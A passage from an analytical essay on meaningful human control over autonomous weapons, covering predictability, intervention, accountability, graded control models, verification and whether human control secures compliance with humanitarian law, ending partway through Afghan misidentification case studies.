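Predictability can refer to the device or to the effects of using it. A device is reliable if it rarely fails and responds to the same input in the same way. Its effects are foreseeable if the user can tell beforehand what is likely to happen when she uses it in a given place for a given time. Article 36 described predictability as partly a characteristic of the technology, but more fundamentally of how the technology interacts with its environment. Even software that follows fixed rules can have surprising effects if an unexpected vehicle comes into view.

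Suppose a loitering munition searches for military trucks, and its software mistakes one in every thousand civilian vehicles it examines for a target, an error rate *p* of 0.001. If it examines *r* different civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, then over a search area of *A* square kilometres and a duration of *T* hours it examines *n* = *r* × *A* × *T* vehicles. The expected number of wrong matches is *p* × *n*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

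| Mission (invented figures) | Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles per km² per hour | Vehicles examined | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stretch of open road | 2 km² | 0.5 hours | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Larger area | 20 km² | 0.5 hours | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Larger area for longer | 20 km² | 5 hours | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| The same on market day | 20 km² | 5 hours | 40 | 4,000 | 4 | 98% |

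The device is equally reliable in all four missions. On the short stretch of road, the officer can reasonably expect it to match no civilian vehicle. On market day, she should expect it to match about four. If the munition has a single warhead, it can't strike them all, but it will probably strike one unless a real target appears first.

A narrower target profile can compensate for a larger mission, up to a point. To bring the five-hour mission with normal traffic back to the risk on the open road, engineers would have to cut the error rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. Article 36 made the same general point in 2017, suggesting that a weapon with broad target profiles might need tighter limits on area and time. The officer can also reduce the traffic. At sea a navy can declare an exclusion zone, and on land troops can put up barriers and signs, although fences and signs around minefields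 protected civilians so poorly that most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

The calculation leaves out some important factors. Real errors tend to cluster, so if the software misidentifies one delivery van, it may misidentify every van of that model. The type of environment matters as well as the size of the area, since a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small part of a town. Circumstances and the commander's intentions can also change during a long mission. A correct match can still lead to an unlawful strike. The munition might correctly identify a military truck that has just parked beside a school, or a truck of the right civilian model that is carrying grain.

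A weapon can also be unpredictable even when it is expected to make few mistakes. On market day, the total of about four is a fairly good forecast, but the officer can't foresee which vehicles the weapon will match, where they will be or who will be inside. She needs this information to judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. A reliable weapon used over a large area can therefore leave her with a good estimate of the overall risk but no real decision about any particular strike.

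None of the lists specifies how much foreseeability is enough. Article 36 gave the example of a weapon that attacks the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. This might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread out over ground she knows less about, her understanding weakens, and at some point a legal assessment stops being reasonable. Article 36 conceded that its elements do not identify that point. The 2020 standard of "reasonable certainty" doesn't identify it either, though a 63 per cent chance of picking out a civilian vehicle would be hard to describe that way.

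### Intervention

For control to be timely, a person must start the attack while the information behind it is still accurate, and must be able to stop it if that information changes. The ability to stop matters more when there is a longer time between launch and strike. A shell lands within a couple of minutes of being fired, so little is likely to change in the meantime, but a munition that searches for five hours may strike long after its user's information has gone out of date. Article 36 therefore said that a capacity to intervene may be necessary for systems that operate over longer periods, while ICRAC demanded a means of aborting every attack.

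A stop button is useful only if a person has enough time to decide whether to press it. For example, again with invented figures, a ship's radar detects an object 6 kilometres away that is approaching at 300 metres per second. The ship's automatic gun must open fire by the time the object is 1.5 kilometres away, which gives a sailor 15 seconds. He needs 4 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to check that the object isn't a friendly or civilian aircraft, and 3 to decide and press the button. That is 17 seconds, two more than he has. If the object flies three times as fast, he has only 5 seconds. If the radar detects the slower object at 12 kilometres, he has 35 seconds, which is enough.

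The sailor has the same button in each case, but he can use it to make an informed decision only in the last. Whether he has to approve the shot or can only veto it makes little difference. If he needs 17 seconds to recognise an airliner and his veto expires after 15, he will recognise it too late to stop the shot.

The crew can still exercise control earlier, by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic, which sector it covers and what speed and course count as a threat. Article 36 noted in 2013 that people defend the legality of such guns on the grounds that the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where and for how long the gun operates. Boulanin and colleagues similarly argue that when an attack develops too fast for human supervision, the force must compensate with tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. For a gun that fires only at fast objects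 closing on a warship in open sea, those limits can largely make up for the lack of supervision. They would make up for much less of it in a busy shipping lane under an air route.

Roff and Moyes address the problem of speed by allowing intervention from "another system, process, or human", on a timescale that may be as short as picoseconds. An automatic cut-out that stops the gun when it detects a civilian transponder would satisfy this. Such a device is worth having because it makes the gun safer, but it doesn't give anyone a decision about the shot. It is better to count it as a limit that a person chose in advance than as human intervention.

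Intervention can fail even when there is enough time. An enemy can jam the communications link, so a weapon that is lawful only under supervision needs a safe way to behave when the link fails. The delay between a user's command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. The user also needs enough information to decide whether to intervene. If her screen shows the weapon's position but not what it is approaching, she has no reason to stop it.

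Supervision also takes more people than the word "autonomous" suggests. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for the number of people needed to operate robots safely, which is one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. By that rule, a single armed drone needs three people, and a swarm of twenty, each with one payload, needs forty-one. A force that buys a swarm to save personnel is unlikely to provide that many. Enough staff is needed for supervision to be possible, but doesn't ensure that it is done well.

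### Accountability

Most lists of these elements include accountability, but whether it belongs with the others is doubtful. An officer may understand a weapon, foresee its effects and be able to stop it while serving in an army that never investigates anyone. She has full control over the attack even though she will never have to answer for it.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a contractor updates a munition's software overnight and unintentionally widens its target profile. The next day an officer launches it within all the limits in her orders, and it hits a bus. Investigators can name the officer, the engineer and the official who approved the update. But the officer didn't know that the profile had changed, and the engineer didn't know where she would use the weapon. The force could punish any of them, yet none of them decided to attack anything like a bus. Prosecuting them would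 also be difficult because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, prosecutors generally have to show intent, knowledge or recklessness.

These cases suggest that accountability results from control. The law on command responsibility fits this reading. As Roff and Moyes explain, a commander is responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by her subordinates only if she had effective control over them. Boulanin and colleagues likewise treat accountability as one of the purposes of control.

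Roff and Moyes reply that accountability, although it comes after the event, also shapes conduct beforehand, because people who expect to face consequences take more care. It also affects engineers and procurement officials, whose work determines whether the operator's information is accurate. On this view, accountability is part of control over the whole organisation, even if it is not part of an individual officer's control over a particular attack.

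That is a fair point, but it concerns control over officers rather than weapons. An army that holds its officers to account has some control over them, whether or not they control their weapons. It seems best to divide accountability in two. Someone must be able to establish who decided what, and on what information, because an attack that nobody can connect to a decision was probably not under anyone's control. Punishment and compensation are separate safeguards, which work properly only if that connection exists.

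### A graded model

A commander who knows the elements still doesn't know how much of each she needs. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single formula for all weapons, since a strict standard would ban ships' guns and a lax one would ban very little. They start from what the person is there to do, and name three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person satisfies the legal conditions for someone to be responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

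They then grade the division of work between person and machine on five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | For targets that people fixed during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
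| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can override it | For purely defensive weapons, such as a ship's gun |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within the mission's goals, with no further human involvement | Incompatible with meaningful control, unless the limits on space and time are extremely strict |

A state could go below the default only under internationally agreed exceptions, each written as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe what the weapon is for, where the force will use it and how it works, and the "then" part would set the minimum level. For instance, if a weapon only defends an inhabited site against incoming rockets, then L4 is enough. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or operating in a swarm, would always move the minimum towards L1 or L2.

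Amoroso and Tamburrini test the model on missiles that find their own way to a target after launch. Suppose an operator identifies a particular line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini place this case at L1, although it looks like L5 because the missiles distribute the targets among themselves. Their reason is that the operator has defined the mission in such detail that the targeting decisions are clearly hers.

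They reach a different conclusion about the British Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn on a map. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, but she has not chosen them, so they would not grant an exception. The missile's history partly supports this view. An earlier version worked only in this autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification to let a person select the target with a laser.

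The model's great advantage is that it allows for the ship's gun without allowing everything else. But its levels, like the "in the loop" labels, don't show how carefully an operator reviews targets. L2 covers both an operator who rushes through forty targets an hour and one who studies two candidates all afternoon. Separate requirements on training and design are meant to address this. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if approval amounts to rubber-stamping, a weapon that looks remote-controlled is in effect autonomous.

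The rules can also conflict. If a loitering munition hunts the only radar in an empty desert, the location favours L3 but the loitering favours L1 or L2, and somebody has to decide which consideration prevails. Because the exceptions need international agreement, a single state could block them in a forum that works by consensus. Navies would then be formally in breach for using guns they have had for decades.

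### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives a more abstract account. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons. The paper applies this idea to a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

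The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. One can test this by asking what the system would do if those reasons changed. In the supply truck example, the officer has a decisive reason not to strike once she sees the grain. A piloted drone lets her act on that reason, but a munition without a link to her does not, so the munition fails the tracking condition.

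The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and must understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. In the overnight update example, investigators can trace the causes of the strike to several people, but the condition fails if none of them was in a position to understand what the weapon might do after the update.

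This account explains why a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. An operator who approves every target by reflex adds nothing to tracking, because he would approve whatever was on the screen. A ship's gun in open sea may track human reasons quite well even if nobody approves its shots, because the crew would rarely have a reason to spare anything that meets its targeting criteria there. The same gun would do worse under a crowded air route. The account can also include engineers and planners, because their decisions affect how the system responds.

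The tracking condition is hard to apply, partly because people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A commander may want speed and a lawyer restraint, while nearby villagers have their own reasons. The choice of reasons also affects how control relates to lawful conduct. If a weapon only has to respond to its commander's actual reasons, a commander who wants to kill civilians can meet the condition. If it has to respond to good moral reasons, that commander's attack fails the condition, but only because the definition of control now includes some good behaviour. Operators "in control" would then be more likely to act lawfully, but we could not infer from this what happens when a force gives its operators better information or a stop button.

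The graded model is more useful than tracking and tracing for drafting a treaty, because states can write its levels and exceptions into law. Tracking and tracing work better for assessing a particular arrangement, since analysts who use them ask whether a person's reasons could have changed the result.

### What outsiders can verify

A treaty that required these elements would need a way to check them, and some are much easier to check than others. The easiest are measures that a force must make public for them to work, such as an exclusion zone at sea or warning signs on land. Inspectors with access to a weapon could also measure its error rate, confirm that it shuts down outside its permitted area, and time its response to an abort command.

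These tests show what the weapon could do on the day of the inspection. New software can quickly change that, and some weapons have more than one mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that can reportedly operate fully autonomously, although its owners do not seem to have used it that way. An inspector could confirm that capability but not how soldiers would use the gun in a war. Article 36 therefore wanted a new review whenever a force changes the software or connects existing components in a new way.

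States carry out weapon reviews themselves, if at all, and rarely have to show anyone the results. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 noted that Britain published neither its weapon reviews nor its rules of engagement, which would contain many of the limits on area, duration and targets. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the government's own account of how much control its forces exercised.

Records of each attack could close part of this gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini take up a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states record every engagement and hand the record to a treaty organisation if there is enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. A good record could establish who approved a strike, what the screen showed and how long the person took, so forty approvals at two seconds each would be strong evidence that nobody deliberated.

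Understanding and judgement are the hardest elements to verify, and a force can easily claim them. Inspectors can check whether the operator had the information, the time and the means to stop the attack, and they can test her on how the weapon works, but they can't observe whether she thought about the people on the road. Even if the record shows that she took two minutes over each target, she may not have spent that time studying the picture.

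## The argument from control to lawful conduct, premise by premise

Suppose the operator did study the picture for the full two minutes. It doesn't follow that the strike she approved was lawful. Many supporters of meaningful human control expect that it usually would be, and their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Lawful attacks depend on judgement in context. Someone or something has to assess whether this target is military, whether the expected harm is excessive, and which precautions are feasible.
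2. Machines cannot supply that judgement.
3. Meaningful human control puts a person in a position to supply it.
4. A person in that position will supply it, and will act on it.
5. Meaningful human control therefore secures compliance with international humanitarian law.

Supporters rarely set out the argument in full, but the British government came close. According to Article 36, ministers tended to tell Parliament that an operator controls each drone strike and can therefore ensure that it follows the rules. In a November 2012 written answer about the Reaper, a remotely piloted armed drone, the government went straight from saying that the crew decides when to release a weapon to saying that targets are "always positively identified as legitimate military objectives".

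The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4. Premises 1 and 2 explain why a force could not get the same result from a machine alone. If engineers built a machine that could judge proportionality, human control might still secure compliance, but it would no longer be the only way. If people in control often misjudge or ignore the law, the conclusion fails no matter how bad the machines are.

### Judgement, machines and the operator's position

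Premise 1 is strongest for proportionality, since the treaty gives no formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. It is weaker for distinction. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics exaggerate how often an attacker has to work out what a target is thinking. A uniform is usually enough to make a soldier a lawful target. Soldiers surrender through a few recognised signs, such as raising their hands or waving a white flag. Under the ICRC's guidance, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on the objective purpose of the act and generally not on the person's state of mind.

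Heller accepts that intent sometimes matters. In a Human Rights Watch example he discusses, two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. Human Rights Watch thinks a soldier could recognise a game where a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. For Heller, the question is whether a soldier would be more likely than a machine to identify the guns as toys. He is right that the law is mostly about conduct, but it can take judgement to tell what someone is doing. A man with one arm raised may be surrendering or signalling to his unit.

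The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued for premise 2 in 2012. *Beyond the Ban* (2022), by Lena Trabucco and Heller, summarises his three reasons. Sensors might establish that something is a human being, but not much else. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. And the common sense a soldier uses on the battlefield may be beyond what computers can calculate.

Sensors and image recognition have improved a lot since then. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorts photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95 per cent accuracy, roughly as well as people. That is a much easier task than recognising a camouflaged soldier through smoke. Trabucco and Heller accept that machine judgement lagged behind human judgement when they wrote, but suggest that a force could compensate by letting a weapon attack only unquestionably lawful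 targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) contains the more basic objection that critics misunderstand what distinction requires and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

Premise 2 is easier to defend as a claim about a particular weapon in a particular place, because claims about what machines cannot do often go out of date. A munition that can't tell a truckload of grain from a truckload of shells can't judge whether to strike the truck, even if some future system might be able to.

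Premise 3 is true if the person has the information, time and means to intervene that control requires. The operator who receives forty targets an hour does not have them. Heller expects this problem to get worse, because nobody will be able to monitor what fast weapons and large swarms attack. If he is right, meaningful control will often be impossible, but we still won't know how people behave when they have it.

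### The compliance assumption

Premise 4 is the compliance assumption: that an operator who retains sufficient control over a weapon will use it as international humanitarian law requires.

Trabucco and Heller find a similar premise in the legal case for banning autonomous weapons. They argue that the case rests on the explicit assumption that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law and never will, and on the "implicit assumption" that human soldiers reliably can. They find neither self-evident, and point to the number of civilians soldiers have killed after misidentifying them.

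They argue against the legal case against autonomous weapons in general and don't examine meaningful human control as a remedy. The case against autonomous weapons and the case for human control are easy to confuse, but a person could consistently believe that machines will break the law and that people in control of them will break it too.

Heller extended the criticism to meaningful human control a year later. He argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare the weapons with an idealised human who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps anger and fear out of decisions and acts on what he decides. Heller took ICRAC's strict conditions, such as full awareness of the target area, as typical of meaningful control. In his view, only someone as rational as this idealised human could meet them, and supporters take it for granted that operators can. He added that operators also trust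 machines too much or too little, and concluded that states should rely on human certification before combat instead.

In a footnote, Heller quotes the legal scholar Connal Parsley's remark that the human in meaningful human control is "entirely presupposed", but Parsley was making a different point. *Automating Authority* (Parsley 2021) argues that the concept presupposes a person who is unaffected by technology and can reflect consciously even in a highly automated setting. Parsley thinks people and machines are inseparable in this context, and he worries about what happens to legal authority if it depends on such a person. An operator could obey every rule of war and still not be the independent human the concept presupposes, because software shaped everything she knew about the target.

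The compliance assumption combines two claims, that the operator will judge correctly and that she will act on her judgement. Trabucco and Heller's evidence is about the first claim. It is relevant to an officer who mistakes sacks of grain for shells, but has little bearing on one who recognises the grain and fires anyway.

Trabucco and Heller also tend to treat a misidentification as a violation, but a reasonable mistake isn't necessarily a breach of the law, even if it destroys a civilian truck. Figures on mistakes therefore measure harm to civilians more directly than they measure how often soldiers break the law.

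### Six steps for comparing people and machines

Trabucco and Heller regard the choice between soldiers and machines as an empirical question that nobody has studied systematically. They propose that researchers take each principle of humanitarian law in turn and follow six steps:

1. Identify the mental tasks that a combatant, whether human or machine, must complete to comply reliably.
2. Establish how well autonomous weapons currently perform those tasks.
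3. Project how much the weapons might improve.
4. Establish how well human soldiers currently perform the same tasks.
5. Determine whether the soldiers' performance can improve.
6. Map the situations in which machines would comply better than people, and those in which people would comply better than machines.

They illustrate the first step with a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked in an area where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, the attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, and civilian rather than military, and that it is carrying building supplies for civilian use and not, for example, ammunition. In a second example, women are cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has previously attacked. The attacker must tell ordinary clothes from a uniform, notice that nobody is wearing the distinctive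 sign of an armed group, and distinguish cutting grass from digging a fighting position and sickles from rifles.

Breaking the rule into tasks helps to show where a person or machine is likely to fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a soldier gets each of the four truck tasks right 95 per cent of the time. A machine gets each of the first three right 99 per cent of the time but identifies the load correctly only 70 per cent of the time. If errors on the tasks are independent, the soldier gets all four right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴) and the machine about 68 per cent (0.99³ × 0.70). The machine is worse overall even though it is better at three of the four tasks. An image-recognition test that left out the load would make the machine look safer.

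Trabucco and Heller did not carry out the programme. They discuss only distinction, and describe their own comparison as impressionistic. They infer from research on stress, fatigue and bias that machines will eventually outperform soldiers in at least some situations, which is plausible but still a forecast.

The programme compares soldiers with autonomous weapons, whereas the demand for meaningful human control concerns a person and a weapon working together. Researchers can't predict how the pair would perform from their separate scores, because the person might catch the machine's mistakes or approve them without looking. To test meaningful human control, they would also have to test the pair.

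The programme also measures only ability. A soldier who correctly identifies the truck, the load and the driver and then destroys the truck out of spite would get full marks on all four tasks. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to study what soldiers do in real wars.

### Three claims about control and compliance

The claim that control "secures" compliance might mean that control is necessary for compliance, that it makes compliance likely, or that more control produces more compliance. One of these can be true while another is false, as the invented figures below show. In these figures, each force carries out similar attacks with and without control, and "likely" means at least 90 lawful attacks out of 100.

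| Force | Lawful attacks per 100 with control | Lawful attacks per 100 without control | Is control necessary? | Does control make compliance likely? | Does more control mean more compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 98 | No | Yes | No |
| B | 60 | 40 | No | No | Yes |
| C | 60 | 0 | Perhaps | No | Yes |

The entry for Force C is "perhaps" because a hundred failures without control don't prove that the next attempt must fail.

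Only the claim that control makes compliance likely needs something close to the full compliance assumption. Control could be necessary for compliance and still be far from sufficient. An officer may have to know what is in the truck to comply with the law, but knowing doesn't make her comply. The claim about more and less control requires only that people with more control comply better than people with less, even if both comply poorly.

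The ICRC has mostly claimed that control is necessary for lawful conduct. It wrote in 2019 that AI systems used in attacks "must enable combatants to make these judgements", meaning the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require (quoted in Jensen, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2020). It did not say that combatants would then make them well. States have used similar language. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), the Chair of the expert group wrote in April 2026 that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed".

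Trabucco and Heller nevertheless use an ICRC statement to illustrate the implicit assumption. In it, the ICRC argues that using autonomous weapons against people "should be ruled out" because protecting civilians and wounded soldiers requires humans to make difficult legal assessments. Trabucco and Heller's criticism is fair if the ICRC expects a ban to protect people better, since that depends on how well the humans who replace the machines perform, but not if the ICRC means only that the law requires a person to make these assessments.

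A single lawful attack with nobody in control would disprove the claim that control is necessary. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down a missile over empty sea while nobody is watching looks like such a case. A supporter could reply that the crew had control because it set the gun's limits beforehand. But if setting limits is enough, the claim rules out few weapons. A supporter could also say that the law requires human judgement, so an attack without it is unlawful whatever it hits. The evidence for that would be legal texts and state practice, but Boulanin and colleagues found no general answer in existing law.

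The British answer about the Reaper implies that control makes compliance likely, or even certain. So does a later remark by the Chair, who said at the preparatory meeting in September 2026, after the talks had ended, that the purpose of requiring control and human judgment was "to ensure compliance" with the law. To show that control has this effect, researchers would need a complete list of the attacks that operators controlled, a record of what each operator knew, and an independent assessment of whether each attack was lawful. They would also have to separate easy cases from hard ones, because a force that mostly attacks isolated radars could have an excellent overall record even if its officers broke the law whenever civilians were nearby.

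Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum to delegates at the weapons talks, mainly argues that people do better than machines. The organisation wrote that control "promotes compliance", that people usually understand tone of voice and body language because they can identify with others, and that empathy can act as a check on killing. It also wrote that control "guarantees" that human perception and judgement inform the decision. That claim is too strong if a person can approve targets by reflex. Even if it were true, control would guarantee only that someone uses judgement, and people can use judgement and still act unlawfully.

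Human Rights Watch clearly expected some people in control of weapons to break the law. One of its reasons for requiring control was that courts could then punish a commander or operator for an unlawful attack. The critics' charge therefore fits its optimism about human judgement, but not its view of whether people would obey the law.

Heather Roff, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Richard Moyes on meaningful human control, rejects the idea that direct control is always better. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), she argues that meaningful human control was always about the rules and processes people create for using force, and never about physical control over a weapon. She thinks it would be illogical to choose an unguided mortar over a more accurate weapon merely because a person fires the mortar, since that choice might cause more harm.

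To test whether more control produces more compliance, researchers would have to vary the control while keeping the missions the same. Wartime figures could easily mislead them. If a force keeps people closely involved in attacks on towns but lets weapons operate alone at sea, the attacks with more control may have the worse record because they are harder to carry out lawfully. Researchers could avoid this problem in a simulator by randomly assigning operators to select targets, approve them or supervise. They would learn a lot about mistakes but much less about deliberate violations, because a simulator doesn't reproduce motives such as revenge.

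Article 36's position does not quite match any of these claims. In the 2013 footnote where it conceded that people can choose to break the rules, it argued that the law gets its force from people repeatedly choosing to comply, and gave customary law as the example. On this view, an operator's choice to comply has value only if she could have chosen to break the law. Article 36 doubted that anyone would argue for deploying machines that were free to break it.

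This reason for human control is coherent and doesn't assume every operator will behave well. It still depends on a good deal of compliance, because if operators usually chose to violate the rules, their choices would weaken the law. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) avoid this dependence by opposing autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on hostilities better than people do.

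### A dilemma about the definition

Supporters might try to close the gap between control and lawful conduct by defining control to include lawful conduct. The concept leaves room for this, since Roff and Moyes described it as a space for discussion and negotiation. But supporters then face a dilemma, which is an inference from the definitions used in the works above. None of them presents it in this form.

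If the definition of meaningful human control includes lawful conduct, the assumption that operators in control will obey the law is true by definition. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, comes close to such a definition. It defines exercising meaningful human control as taking whatever measures are necessary to ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. On this definition, a force that carries out an unlawful attack must have lacked meaningful control. An inspector therefore couldn't tell from the controls alone whether an operator had meaningful control. Even if she confirmed that he had good information, plenty of time and a working abort command, she would still need to know whether he had acted lawfully.

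Suppose instead that control consists only of things like information, time and the ability to intervene. The philosopher Nathan Wood, who takes a view of this kind, gives the example of a person who fires a gun blindly into the air (Wood 2026). Wood says the person has control over the gun and is exercising it in a negligent and criminal way. On this view, an inspector can check for control without first deciding whether the attack was lawful. But whether people who have control obey the law must then be settled by evidence rather than by definition.

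An extreme case helps us choose between these options. A colonel watches a market through a drone's camera for an hour. He knows that everyone there is a civilian, he knows exactly what his missile will do, and he can divert it until the last second. A complete record shows that the decision is his. He fires because he wants to terrorise the town.

If meaningful control includes lawful conduct, the colonel never had it. That is hard to accept, because the decision to use force was entirely his. This definition would also undermine one of the main arguments for control. Human Rights Watch wants commanders to have control so that courts can hold them responsible, but the worst offenders could always say that they lacked it.

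It is more natural to say that the colonel had perfect control and used it to commit a crime. His case then refutes the claim that control guarantees compliance, but not the claim that control makes compliance likely, because officers like him may be rare. It also shows that control can make a violation easier. A munition that homes only on radar signals would be useless to him for attacking a market without a radar, whereas a piloted drone would let him strike any target he chose.

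Wood sets such cases aside by assuming that people and states act in good faith. He argues that if we assume bad faith, no rules will matter and discussing control is pointless. But rules can matter even when some people act in bad faith. An army usually contains some people who want to obey the law, some who don't and many who could go either way, and rules backed by records and punishment may influence the last group most. Good faith also means only that people try to comply, so even if Wood's assumption held, we wouldn't know how often they succeed.

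Supporters could add training, legal advice and records of each attack to the definition of meaningful human control. Inspectors could check these measures, which are distinct from lawful conduct but might make it more likely. Adding them seems better than building compliance itself into the definition, but someone would still have to find out whether they work.

### Judging the attack instead of the control

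Some lawyers, including the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen, would say the colonel's case shows that control is the wrong thing to look at. The colonel's attack is unlawful because he aims at civilians, however well he controls the weapon. Jensen argues that a fixation on the amount of human control distracts from the most important question, which is whether autonomous weapons can select and attack targets lawfully.

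On his reading, the rules on precautions require a particular analysis before an attack, but they don't require a human to carry it out. He thinks autonomous systems may eventually do it as well as people, or better. He also cites Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the law of war centres on humans only because of its history.

This view could even favour autonomous weapons. Trabucco and Heller argue that, because states have a duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm, a state with an autonomous weapon that complied with the law better than its soldiers would be legally required to use it.

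Jensen's approach avoids the dilemma because he doesn't infer anything from control. But it can't remove people from the assessment entirely, because lawfulness depends partly on what the attacker expected. Investigators therefore can't judge whether an attack was lawful from the damage alone. If software carried out the analysis, they would need to know which factors it included and why someone thought it was fit for the purpose.

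Boulanin and colleagues conclude that obeying the law requires users to be able to foresee a weapon's effects reliably, keep its operation within legal limits, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. None of these abilities necessarily requires a person to approve each strike. But they overlap with the elements of meaningful control, so a force that cared only about lawful attacks would still need much of what supporters of control ask for.

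It would also need a way to judge attacks in advance. A commander has to decide whether to send an autonomous weapon or an officer with a piloted drone before she can know whether the attack will be lawful. She might rely on trials of the weapon or on the officer's record, but in both cases she is using past conduct to predict conduct in conditions that may be different.

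## Operators who try to obey the law and get it wrong

Soldiers who use ordinary weapons choose their own targets, so their record is an obvious source of evidence on how well people judge targets. Critics of human control cite cases in which soldiers apparently meant to obey the law but mistakenly attacked civilians or their own side. These cases test one half of the compliance assumption, that an operator in control will judge correctly.

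### The figure from Afghanistan

The critics' main statistic comes from a study that the analyst Larry Lewis wrote for CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works for the US military. Lewis thought that many states in the CCW talks treated human control over the final decision to fire as the solution to the risk to civilians. He tested this against American operations since 2001, relying mainly on earlier reviews such as *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which he had written for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the Pentagon's Joint Staff. He also described six mistaken attacks, three on civilians and three on friendly forces.

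Lewis found that misidentification, in which soldiers aimed at civilians they had mistaken for military targets, caused "about half of all U.S.-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan". In cases of collateral damage, soldiers hit their intended target but also harmed nearby civilians they had not seen. Lewis did not give the number of casualties, the dates the figure covered or how analysts had classified each case.

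Trabucco and Heller cite Lewis for a much broader claim, that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war. Lewis's figure covers only casualties that American forces caused. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of the harm done by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, cites an estimate that insurgents caused over 80 per cent of civilian casualties. If so, American forces caused less than 20 per cent, and their misidentifications caused less than about 10 per cent, assuming the two figures cover similar periods.

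Lewis's narrower figure still suggests that more accurate bombs and smaller warheads could prevent only part of the harm, because in about half of the cases the soldiers were aiming at the civilians they hit. But the figure counts casualties rather than decisions, so one airstrike that hits twenty people adds as much to it as twenty separate mistakes by snipers that each hit one person.

### The girls cutting grass

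Trabucco and Heller's example of women cutting grass comes from one of Lewis's cases. According to CNA, on 15 May 2011 American soldiers at a mountain observation post in Kunar Province saw four people on the next ridge. The soldiers' commander believed the four were about to attack and approved a strike in self-defence. An hour later the district police reported that the strike had killed one girl and wounded four. They were aged between 6 and 17 and had been gathering grass for their animals.

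| What the soldiers saw or knew | What they inferred | What was happening | How it affected the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who seemed to be digging and moving rocks | They were improving a fighting position | They were cutting grass | Ordinary work looked hostile |
| Nobody was wearing a headscarf | They were men | The girls were carrying the grass in their headscarves | A sign that they were civilians disappeared |
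| An object slung over one person's back | It was a weapon | They had metal sickles | Suspicious people became armed people |
| The enemy had attacked from nearby before, and had attacked every day that week | Another attack was coming | There is no sign that one was | The threat seemed imminent |

Only some of these errors were visual. The soldiers were right that nobody was wearing a headscarf, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. They also had good reason to expect an attack that day, but that was weak evidence that these people would carry it out.

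The errors probably reinforced one another too. Someone who already believes that men are digging in at an ambush site is more likely to mistake a long metal object for a rifle. A sharper camera might have corrected the mistake about the sickles but not the one about the headscarves. The soldiers also seem to have missed someone, since they counted four people and the strike hit five.

### Three and a half hours of video

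Another case in the CNA study suggests that people don't always do better when they have more time and are in a safer position than the soldiers in Kunar, who believed they were in danger. On 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team in Uruzgan Province heard that enemy forces were about to attack. The remote crew of a Predator drone saw two cars driving towards the team and assumed they were hostile.

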